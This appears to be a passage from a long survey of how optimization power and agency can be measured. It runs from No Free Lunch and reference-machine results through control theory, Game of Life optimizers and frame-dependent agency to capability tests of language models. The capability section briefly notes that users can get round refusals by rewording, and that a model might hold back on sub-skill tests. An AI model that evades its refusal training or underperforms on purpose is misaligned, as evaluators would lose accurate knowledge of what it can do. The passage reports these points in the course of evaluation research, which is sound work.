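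The theorem therefore doesn't show that all searchers are equally good at the problems people actually have. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving results and that the theorems are no reason to adopt it. Wolpert and Macready's geometric result is that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems. This carries over to potential optimization power, so a high potential score always reflects a fit between a process and a weighting. Yudkowsky's preference for orderly, lawful universes is a reasonable weighting for creatures that live in one, but it is reasonable because of a fact about that universe.

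The same problem affects realised scores when they are used for prediction. Wolpert and Macready also show that an algorithm's past behaviour on a function does not by itself justify predictions about its later behaviour on the same function. A long record of good outcomes is evidence that more will follow only if we assume something about how the process and its problem are related. People usually have good grounds for such assumptions, but the record alone doesn't provide them.

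### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter avoided equal weights by halving an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. The length of that description depends on the language it is written in, which is formally set by the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little in data compression. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, so the choice of machine can greatly affect a weighted sum.

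Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of weights can overturn the ranking of agents. In one construction, they take AIXI, the ideal agent that scores highest under the original weights, and define an environment in which its first action leads to minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. They then choose new weights that still satisfy the formal requirements but give this environment, say, 99.9% of the total. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that takes any other first action scores at least 0.999.

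A second construction, the "dogmatic prior", gives about half the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but gives no reward after the agent deviates. An ideal agent that starts with these beliefs will follow the policy unless it already expects very little future reward. The policy can be any computable one, so under some weights "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. If only rewards within a fixed number of steps count, there is a machine on which every policy gets the same score.

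Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept a machine only if short programs can translate between it and an agreed reference machine. But choosing the reference machine raises the same problem, and a dogmatic machine could still pass the test. Running an ordinary machine's programs on a dogmatic one may take only about 10 extra bits if the agent is to follow the prescribed policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, partly because the program has to specify the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is short.

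Leike and Hutter's result shows that weighting environments by simplicity does not make an agent's score a property of the agent alone, because the score still depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Someone who fixes a sensible machine before looking at any agents still gets a definite ranking, and the result is no reason to think that ranking is bad.

Even with a complete specification, no program can correctly decide for every possible agent whether it meets a given standard of general performance, as Majumdar proves. An evaluator can still estimate an agent's average performance by running it on sampled tasks, but has no general procedure for proving that the agent meets the standard.

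### How much a controller owes to information

Control theory offers a more modest kind of separation, which divides a single achievement into parts. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, consider a controller that tries to make an uncertain system more predictable. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $H$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a coin whose position is known. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a handbrake, while a closed-loop controller looks first. Their main theorem says

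$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left-hand side is the entropy the controller removes when it can observe the system. The first term on the right is the most it could remove with the same set of actions without observing. The last term is the mutual information between the system's initial state $X$ and the controller's state $C$, which is the number of bits the controller has sensed. Each bit sensed therefore lets the controller remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could remove without observing. Touchette and Lloyd first stated this bound in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*.

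Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller can only flip it or leave it. If the controller can't observe the switch, it can't reduce the entropy below 1 bit, because the switch is equally likely to be up or down whether or not it is flipped. If the controller can observe the switch, it can flip it only when it is down, so the switch always ends in the up position. The controller has then used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy.

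If the sensor gives the wrong reading 10% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits. The switch then ends up in the right position 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the controller has again removed exactly as many bits as it sensed. A controller with a reset button that always puts the switch up doesn't need to sense anything.

| Controller | Entropy removable without looking (bits) | Information sensed (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) |
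|---|---|---|---|
| Flips or leaves, no sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips or leaves, sensor wrong 10% of the time | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Flips or leaves, perfect sensor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a reset button, no sensor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the aim is for the switch to be up, the controllers in the last two rows both have a realised optimization power of 1 bit. The theorem shows that one achieved this through information and the other through equipment. This is close to the distinction people want when they try to separate an agent's skill from the advantages of its position.

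A controller can't always achieve the reduction this limit allows. Suppose the switch is already up 90% of the time, so its entropy is 0.47 bits, and the sensor is again wrong 10% of the time. The sensor now provides about 0.21 bits of information about the switch. But when it reads "down", the switch is equally likely to be up or down, because correct and false "down" readings each occur 9% of the time. Flipping the switch on that reading gains nothing, and no other rule based on the sensor does better than leaving the switch alone, so the controller can't achieve any of the 0.21-bit reduction.

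The two terms also don't separate a process's contribution from its environment's. How much a controller senses depends on its sensor, the lighting and how uncertain the switch's state was to begin with, as well as on any intelligence it has. For example, an expert in a dark room would get no credit for information.

Entropy also ignores preferences. A controller built to leave the switch up but wired in reverse will always leave it down. It removes a full bit of entropy, but its optimization power is 0 because it always reaches the worst outcome. Touchette and Lloyd's bound measures how narrowly a controller confines a system, but judging whether the system ends up in the right place requires a preference ordering. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions, which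 can represent some preferences.

### What success in many settings implies

If a process does well in enough different situations, its success may reveal something about what is inside it. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider interventions on an agent's environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of these. Any agent that comes close to the best possible decision under all of them must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment, which describes what causes what and how strongly. The closer the agent comes, the more accurate the model must be.

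A simple bet shows how an observer can extract such a model from behaviour. An agent wins 1 point for correctly guessing whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is normally on 20% of the time. An experimenter announces that she will force it on with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. The lamp is then on with probability $q + 0.2(1-q)$, so the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when $q$ passes 0.375. An observer who doesn't know the 20% figure can calculate it from the value of $q$ at which the agent changes its guess. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

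Their theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This assumption fits a system that classifies images or predicts prices, but it excludes steering, which optimization power is supposed to measure. The theorem also allows for exceptions in finely tuned environments, where some variable has no effect on the agent's expected utility, so the agent's choices carry no information about that variable.

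Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents that do act on their surroundings. The environment has a finite number of states, and an action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The theorem covers any agent that achieves every goal of this kind at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

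$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. For example, suppose a lever works with some unknown probability. The agent can press a red button and then try to have the lever work at most $k$ times in a series of pulls, or press a blue button and aim for more than $k$. A competent agent chooses the more likely result. As $k$ increases, its choice switches from blue to red, and the value of $k$ at the switch shows roughly how often the lever works.

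For a lever that works half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 when $n = 51$ and about 0.0105 when $n = 5{,}001$. Making the error bound ten times smaller requires goals about a hundred times longer.

Short-term success implies much less. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach on its next step, even if its choices can't be used to usefully narrow down the environment's transition probabilities. A realised score needs only a single good outcome, which is even weaker evidence of what the agent knows. These results link broad success to knowledge that the process carries with it, which favours potential scores.

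The guarantee holds only if the agent is competent at every goal in the family the observer uses, and real agents rarely are. Richens and colleagues therefore tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A low average failure rate was therefore enough in this small environment, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

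Two papers from 2026 change the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. An agent that randomises still needs a model, although an observer can estimate that model less accurately from the agent's choices. The paper also shows that the result holds for agents that are competent at a much smaller family of goals than the original theorem assumes.

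Lu and colleagues drop the requirement of general competence. Their method tests one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. In the lever example, with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, their bound on the error is about 0.043 instead of 0.105. However, the algorithm that certifies a transition needs its true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model but can't discover facts the evaluator doesn't know.

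Lu and colleagues argue that a capable agent is likely to understand its environment in pieces, and that some pieces matter far more than others. An agent that shops online may fail at everything if it can't log in, but it doesn't need to understand pages it never visits. On this view, users most need to know whether the agent can handle the few steps a particular plan depends on, and an average over goals hides this. They would learn more from a list of certified steps than from a single potential score.

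None of these theorems shows that a process is independent of its environment. The model that Richens and colleagues recover describes one environment, and an agent that has learned it may know nothing about another. Success across goals also doesn't guarantee success across environments. Richens and colleagues describe a case with two variables, where one causes the other. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing which is the cause, because either direction predicts the same results from its actions. But the direction matters if somebody intervenes on one of the variables. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, so a potential score that varies only the goals can overestimate how well a process will do in other environments.

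The 2025 theorem also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes environments with dungeons, fatal mistakes, or the heavens and hells that caused trouble for Leike and Hutter. The theorem shows that a model is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent that knows its environment well can still fail because it plans badly, and its achievements will then understate its knowledge.

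### The 2023 result on measures of optimization

The LessWrong post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviewed several ways to score optimization using a baseline and a set of preferences. One commenter objected that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's optimization power may mostly reflect where they are. Adjusting the baseline to the location would help, but the commenter thought finding the right baseline was "the entire problem". Estimating how unlikely a taco is in a desert already requires knowing what makes tacos hard to get there.

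A sequel in August 2023 set out six reasonable conditions for a score based on utilities. The score should change smoothly with its inputs. It should stay the same when all the utilities are multiplied by a positive number, or when a constant is added to them. It should be zero when expected utility hasn't changed from the baseline, and higher when expected utility is higher. The score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its possible results. The sequel proved that a score meets all six only if it is expected utility itself, shifted so that the baseline scores zero and rescaled by some factor. Such a score doesn't measure optimization as a quantity distinct from expected utility.

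This conclusion does not apply to Yudkowsky's formula, which violates some of the conditions, including the one that ties the score to expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A process that always reaches the middle outcome scores 0.58 bits. A process that chooses between the best and worst outcomes by a fair coin toss averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is 2 instead of 3. A potential score that averages bits over starting states has the same fault, because the weights on those states act like the coin's probabilities.

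The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition instead. His score for an improvement is the smallest change to the baseline distribution, measured in bits, that would achieve at least the same expected utility. It meets the other five conditions, but a gamble's score is no longer the average of its results' scores. Anyone who uses it to measure potential must therefore still decide whether to combine the starting states before or after calculating the score.

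## Physical and simulated systems with no clear boundary

Every score described so far requires someone to decide where the process ends and its environment begins. This is easy for a king and his throne, but harder for a tree in a field or a moving pattern in a computer simulation. Calculating a potential score means holding the process fixed while varying the starting state, which is impossible if nobody can pick out the process.

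### Optimization as a property of whole systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) avoids this decision by defining optimization as something a whole system does. An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way.

One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It keeps an estimate $x$ and repeatedly applies the rule

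$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2-2)$$

The last part, $4x(x^2-2)$, is the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$, which is lowest when $x^2 = 2$, so each step moves the estimate downhill. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the program will still arrive at the square root of two. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone did that to a central variable.

With these settings, the basin is smaller than the one Flint describes, which contains every number the computer can represent. Any estimate between 0 and about 15.8 leads back to √2. An estimate of −1 leads to −√2, and an estimate of 100 makes each step overshoot by more than the last, so the program never converges.

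The program stops when it is within about 0.0000000006 of the answer. If the baseline is a random number between 0 and 15.8, getting that close scores about 34 bits. The program does equally well from every start in that range, so its potential score over the range doesn't depend on how the starts are weighted, unlike the courtier's and the farmer's. The weighting does matter if the starting states include −1 or 100.

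A ball in a small valley is also an optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone shoves it on the way down, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system with the robot recovers from disturbances that gravity alone can't overcome. Flint calls this robustness, which covers how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be.

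The robot also introduces weaknesses. Flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it, whereas few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Another could reverse a sign in the robot's code, so that it takes the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can produce a system that still optimizes but has a different target. The ball on its own isn't retargetable, because no microscopic change will reliably send it somewhere else.

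His third measure, duality, is how far an observer can divide a system into an engine that optimizes and an object that it optimizes. The robot is the engine and the ball is the object, but a tree doesn't divide clearly into the two. Flint imagines a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, containing a tree, fertile soil and air. Whether the cube starts with a seed, a sapling or a large tree, its contents develop towards a full-grown tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but not this tendency, and even a tree cut at the base can grow a new trunk.

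Natural selection explains where the tree came from, but it isn't part of the cube. The tree's DNA looks like a better candidate for the engine, but every cell has its own copy, so damaging a few copies changes little. DNA also does nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that feed those cells.

Flint treats engine and object together because many systems that reliably reach a target have no separate engine. Even when there is one, it is part of the same physical world as the object, and a disturbance can affect it too. He compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

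Flint's definition, like potential optimization power, depends on a range of starting states. Yudkowsky's formula measures how improbable the final state was, while Flint looks at whether the system would have reached its target from other starting states. Billiard balls come to rest in an arrangement that chance would almost never repeat, but if someone moves one ball while they are rolling, they end up in a different arrangement. The table is therefore not an optimizing system, and a lottery win fails the same test.

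Flint does not separate an optimizer from its surroundings. The slope of the valley and the air around the tree are parts of the system, and the robot is not scored separately from the valley. The description must also include the energy supply, because any sealed chamber eventually runs down and decays. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or judging the system only up to a chosen time.

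A reviewer on LessWrong thought Flint's definition left out learning. The reviewer argued that an agent can steer a whole class of universes without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming fall into the same category as dangerous AI, although they need very different remedies. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also objects that a tendency to return to a stable state is too permissive as a sufficient condition for agency. Flint doesn't treat that tendency as sufficient, since he counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as an agent.

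The reviewer's point still matters for anyone who wants a score. If the measurer varies only the ball's position in the valley, gravity alone scores as well as gravity and a robot together. The robot raises the score only if the starting states include barriers or other valleys.

### The world without the process

A natural way to score the robot separately is to compare the valley with and without it. Yudkowsky's formula makes this comparison through the baseline distribution, but in June 2012 Armstrong found a difficulty with the approach. The outcomes X0 to X7 in his toy world are complete final states of the world, so each one specifies whether the process exists. The baseline covers eight equally likely worlds without the process. To score a process that always produces X6, the measurer has to match the X6 that contains the process with an X6 that doesn't.

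The measurer must also interpret an X0 that contains the process, even though the process would never allow that world to occur. Armstrong concluded that the measurer needs some form of coarse-graining, which means counting worlds as the same outcome if they differ only in certain ignored details.

For the kingdom, this might mean recording the harvest but not who is on the throne. That works if the king cares only about the harvest. But if he mainly wants to stay king, his preferred outcome never happens in a world without him, so its baseline probability is zero and his score for achieving it is infinite.

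Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related objection in *Meaning and agency* (2023). He used Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving to the airport, where you can predict the arrival but not the turns. Suppose the trip has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one of the 59,049 possible routes gets there on time. Measured against a driver who turns at random, arriving on time counts as about 16 bits of optimization. But if you are 99% sure that your friend will find the right route, even though you may not know it yourself, an on-time arrival counts as about 0.01 bits when measured against your own beliefs.

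To get the 16 bits, you have to leave out your friend's competence while keeping the roads, the car and the traffic. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would contain an "agency detector", because it would have to find the agent before removing it. If so, Yudkowsky's formula would be useful for checking an agent that someone had already found, but not for finding one.

A commenter replied that people do this kind of thing successfully all the time, for example when they judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that it is often clear how to do it, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version could work without a way to detect the agent first.

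A room-tidying robot is one of the clear cases. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader complained that if optimization is measured against someone's expectations, an optimizer's results will look less optimized to anyone who understands how it works. The reply's example is a measurer who thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. With the robot, the room ends up tidy, which scores log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits. Studying the robot's code doesn't lower this score, because the measurer's uncertainty is about the room without the robot. The score rises if the measurer becomes more certain that the room would have stayed untidy.

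The reply added that anyone who distrusts imaginary worlds can run a controlled experiment. The measurer records what happens to a messy room with the robot in it, then recreates the mess and records what happens without the robot. Confirming a high score this way takes many trials. If the room stays untidy in all 100 trials without the robot, the measurer can be 95% confident only that the chance of a tidy room is below about 3%, which supports a score of about 5 bits. Supporting 11 bits would take roughly 6,100 trials.

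The experiment is possible because someone can remove the robot from the room, but a tree has no separable engine to remove. The robot's score of 11 bits also depends on what would happen in its absence. If a flatmate would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the robot would score 1 bit for the same work.

Demski's own proposal uses an observer's beliefs as the baseline, so it doesn't require removing anything from the world. The observer, Alice, regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if, when she pursues that goal herself and learns what Bob chose, she would choose the same. For example, if Bob has seen how a coin landed and Alice hasn't, she should bet as he does.

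This makes the result depend on the observer. One reader pointed out that a strong chess player wouldn't endorse a weaker player's moves, even if a third person would. The basic test also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so Demski suggested ranking people by whose choice Alice would still follow after learning what the other person chose.

Another reader showed that the rankings can be inconsistent. Adviser Z is wrong about a coin toss 1% of the time, and adviser Y is wrong 25% of the time. Adviser X reveals only whether Z is wrong. Alice follows Z over Y and Y over X, but she won't follow Z if X tells her that Z is wrong.

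### Bottle caps, livers and glider guns

Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* challenges the idea that a system is an optimizer whenever some quantity would be much lower without it. A capped bottle keeps its water much more reliably than an open one, which may spill or dry out. If an open bottle had a one-in-a-thousand chance of still holding its water after a year, the cap would score about 10 bits, nearly as much as the tidying robot. Filan considers the cap just a rigid object that some optimizer designed. He accepted that Yudkowsky's account could exclude it, because a cap is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer.

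His second example, his liver, is harder to exclude that way because it is a complicated system. Without his liver, Filan would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to imagine what else the liver could do that would leave him with much more money. Yet it seems wrong to call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance.

Both examples are thought experiments, and varying the circumstances helps with each. One commenter imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle even when people were determined to remove it. An ordinary cap stays on in far fewer situations. The equivalent test for the liver would be a transplant into someone who gives all their money away. The liver would keep that person alive without making them rich. A realised score counts the first owner's savings as the liver's achievement, while a potential score across many owners would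 mostly exclude them.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because water that gets out has no tendency to go back in, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. He declines to classify the liver. The person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and he doesn't think each organ has to be classified.

Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that people could recognise an optimizer from its code without the risk of running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

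Other researchers have looked at what happens when someone disturbs a system piece by piece. Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, is convenient for this. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule does not distinguish agents from their surroundings. Even so, some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, and others, called glider guns, keep producing new gliders.

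In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair proposes ranking the states of a Game of Life board by the number of gliders they contain. A measurer would flip one cell of a board with a glider gun, run the game for 1,000 generations, count the gliders, and repeat this for every cell. Altair hadn't run the calculation, but he expected most flips either to make no difference or to leave almost no gliders. To locate an optimizer, the measurer would look for the cells that the optimizer needs.

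Altair anticipated one kind of false alarm. Changing some empty cells might create a glider that hits the gun, although those cells were never part of the gun. Flipping one cell at a time should mostly prevent this, since a lone live cell in empty space dies at the next step. He also accepted that some optimizers have no particular location. For example, if somebody destroyed all life in one square mile of the Earth, life from elsewhere would eventually fill it again.

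A more serious weakness is that this test would also count Filan's liver as part of the money-making optimizer, because damaging the liver stops its owner from making money. The test finds the parts a result depends on, but some of those parts don't steer the system toward that result.

In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed a large number of Game of Life patterns that maintain or reproduce themselves, and recorded how well each one recovered. Resilience was rare, although they identified structural features that improved it. This kind of recovery is close to Flint's robustness, but the researchers didn't try to find out which cells, if any, were doing the optimizing.

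Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), place a pattern in different surroundings instead of altering its parts. The surroundings are called the context, and a mask marks the hole in the context where the pattern goes. Write $c(p)$ for the board that results from placing pattern $p$ in context $c$. The pattern is robust for a property $P$, within a set of contexts $C$, if

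$$\text{for every } c \in C, \text{ the game starting from } c(p) \text{ reaches a state in } P$$

This is close to a definition of potential optimization power for a world without built-in agents. The contexts are the starting states and $P$ is the target. A pattern seems more like an optimizer as the set of contexts gets larger and the target gets smaller.

Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is an "eater", a pattern that can absorb gliders. If the board contains only an eater and gliders heading towards it, the eater ends up alone. A hypothetical eater that moved around to find and consume other patterns would be more like the ball with the robot. A glider gun is retargetable, because rotating it sends its gliders into a different quarter of the board.

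Krakovna and Kumar worked out these examples by reasoning and reported no experiments. They also left open how to measure the sizes of $C$ and $P$, so their definition doesn't yet give a number. They suspected that it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable, because something in the context might retarget it. For example, a context that changes the input of a computer built inside the game will change what the computer computes.

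The post originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because it becomes empty again after someone adds a few stray cells that can't survive. The post was later corrected, because every finite pattern passes this test if the stray cells land in its empty areas. A pattern can therefore look very robust if the disturbances never reach it, so a long list of contexts isn't enough to show that it is robust.

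The mask also reintroduces a boundary, which someone has to choose before the game starts. The mask has no role afterwards, when the pattern may move, break up or merge with its surroundings. The score applies to an initial arrangement of cells, which may no longer exist when the board reaches its target.

### Embedded agents and reference frames

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) presented the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment. In Legg and Hutter's framework, agent and environment exchange signals, but the environment can't alter the agent's program. Orseau and Ring first let the two share memory. They then have the environment perform all the agent's computations, so the environment's limits on time and space apply to the agent.

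This builds into the score Armstrong's condition from the dispute about exhaustive search, that an agent can use only the computing power it actually has. It also makes encapsulation harder, because moving a program to another environment may change the program as well as its results.

*New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a follow-up by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They thought embedded agents fit the real world better than the traditional framework does, but found that an AI can run into problems of self-reference if it treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive approach lets the agent put off an important task forever.

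Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on choices made by the observer. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is closely related to optimization power. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. Judging each condition requires the observer to make a choice, and together these choices form a reference frame.

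The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which an observer can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Suppose the person reaches X7 on Armstrong's scale with the stick and X4 without it. The person has the stick in half the starting states. If the stick is part of the environment, the person's potential score is 2 bits. If it is part of the process, every starting state includes it and the score is 3 bits. The realised score with the stick in hand is 3 bits either way, but the boundary determines whether we credit those bits to the person alone or to the person and the stick together.

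The choice of goal matters just as much because, as Kosoy noted, an observer can invent a goal to fit any behaviour, even that of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°. Whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on the observer's frame. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

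Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a proof of their claim to later work. They call the observer's choices arbitrary, but frames can still differ in usefulness, and they suggest that observers might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame can agree on the speed.

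Some papers from 2026 look for a boundary in the system itself. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that requiring an external agent to separate a system from its surroundings leads to an infinite regress. A system that determined its own boundary would avoid the regress, but the paper models how a system initiates actions and doesn't work out how the system would determine its boundary.

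*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates whether an agent exists from whether it has influence. An agent requires a stable division between inside and outside, with an interface it can control. Testing whether different choices at the interface lead to different futures outside makes sense only once these exist. The paper measures this influence with a version of empowerment limited to feasible actions. A modeller who gets the interface wrong can mistake an externally imposed schedule for the system's own choice.

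*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which cites Abel and colleagues, develops a way to test whether a group counts as a single agent. One example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly, while the critic learns to predict rewards accurately. Neither part directly maximises the actual reward, but together they act like one agent maximising it.

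Their test is whether a simple model with one agent faithfully represents the causal relationships in the detailed model with two. If it does, the boundary around the pair is justified because it gives correct predictions. The detailed model is still valid, so the test can rule out bad boundaries and still leave more than one.

Jørgensen and colleagues also require an agent's behaviour to differ between at least two settings of the rest of the system. This requirement is meant to exclude goals that any behaviour would satisfy, such as valuing every outcome equally. An observer who has recorded only what the system did in its actual circumstances needs a model of what it would have done in others to check this.

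## Controlled tests of what AI models can do

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so experimenters can restart it from the same state as often as they like and change only its circumstances. Nobody could rerun the idiot king's life in a village this way. These tests measure capability, which is what a model can do under stated conditions, and the results are success rates, task lengths or changes in people's opinions. Converting them into bits of optimization power would require a baseline, such as the chance that random commands would break into a company's network. The tests still bear on the choice between potential and realised scores, because holding the model fixed while varying the conditions shows how much the conditions matter.

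### What counts as trying

Language models often fail a problem when a user words it one way but solve it when the user rewords it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, for example, improves performance on many tasks. Testers therefore need a rule for deciding which conditions count.

The simplest rule credits a model with a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. This is the best-case score again, and it has the same flaw that let a program that can only print sevens score as well as the most capable agent. For example, if a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model can answer correctly without adding the numbers.

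A stricter rule says that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed when it tried. This adapts the conditional analysis of human ability, which says that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Philosophers have debated that analysis since the early twentieth century. A model counts as trying if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task, which doesn't imply that it has a will.

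A tester can check this by changing the prompt. A model that is trying to add will change its answer when 23 becomes 24, but not when "what is 23 + 34?" becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model told to output 57 fails the first check. A model that picks a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, because its answer can change when only the wording changes.

Requiring an attempt excludes lucky guesses and memorised answers, which a plain success rate would count. It also stops refusals from counting as inability. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a user can sometimes get round a refusal by rewording the request. On the conditional analysis, such a model still has the capability, and the training only made it less likely to try. A model also keeps the capability when a filter blocks every harmful output, but the model and filter together lack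 it, and somebody assessing the finished product needs to know what the two can do together.

The analysis works poorly when a model has been trained so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to try a task. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it can do the task. Counting only attempts can also overstate the ability of a model that rarely tries. A model that attempts ten of a hundred problems and solves nine has a 90% success rate on its attempts, but those ten may have been the easiest.

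*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, uses an average instead. It counts a capability as present if average performance over a chosen range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small rewordings. It calls a capability "latent" if prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need more training. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 95% of the time with one prompt and 5% of the time with each of four others. Its best result is 95%, but its average over the five prompts is 23%. The average is a better guide to what a user who picks a prompt at random will get, though the best result matters more if users can search for the prompt that works.

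### Ability and effort

The conditional analysis is a test of whether a model tried, but effort also comes in degrees. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully models use the capabilities they have. They test the sub-skills of a larger task separately, then predict how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully. The gap between predicted and actual performance shows how far the model falls short of full goal-directedness.

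Suppose a task has three steps, and a model completes them 90%, 80% and 95% of the time in separate tests. If the steps are independent, it should complete the whole task about 68% of the time. If it completes only 51%, it has achieved about three-quarters of what its skills allow. Another model that completes each step 70% of the time should finish about 34% of tasks, and if it finishes 33%, it is making almost full use of weaker skills. A score based on results alone would rank the first model higher without showing that it falls further short of its potential.

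Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of goal-directedness to models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, which required gathering information, sustained thinking and carrying out plans. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging it to do its best had only a moderate effect. A realised score can therefore understate a model's potential even under the test's own conditions. This gap matters when assessing danger, because later training might close it without adding any new skill.

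The prediction is only as accurate as the tests of sub-skills. If a model also held back on those tests, the prediction would be too low, and the model would seem to be trying harder than it was. Combining skills may also be hard. If a model loses track of its plan halfway through a long task, it falls short of the prediction because it lacks an ability rather than effort.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same concern about behavioural measures in general, since an agent that consistently fails at a goal may simply be unable to reach it. The study first checked an agent's basic capabilities and then altered its tasks. The agent was robust to changes that left a task equally hard but sensitive to irrelevant cues that resembled goals. The researchers also used probes, small programs designed to read information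 from a model's internal activity, to look for goal-relevant information before and after the agent reasoned. Using probes is similar to inspecting Deep Blue's program instead of waiting to see whether it wins.

Experimenters can also intervene between the steps of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a step $X$ as

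$$\text{Cap}(X;a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a))$$

Here $X = 1$ means that the model succeeds at the step, and $A$ is the state of the earlier answers that the step depends on. The $do$ means that the experimenter sets that state instead of waiting for it to arise. The study compares three cases: the experimenter leaves the earlier answers alone, supplies correct ones, or supplies false ones.

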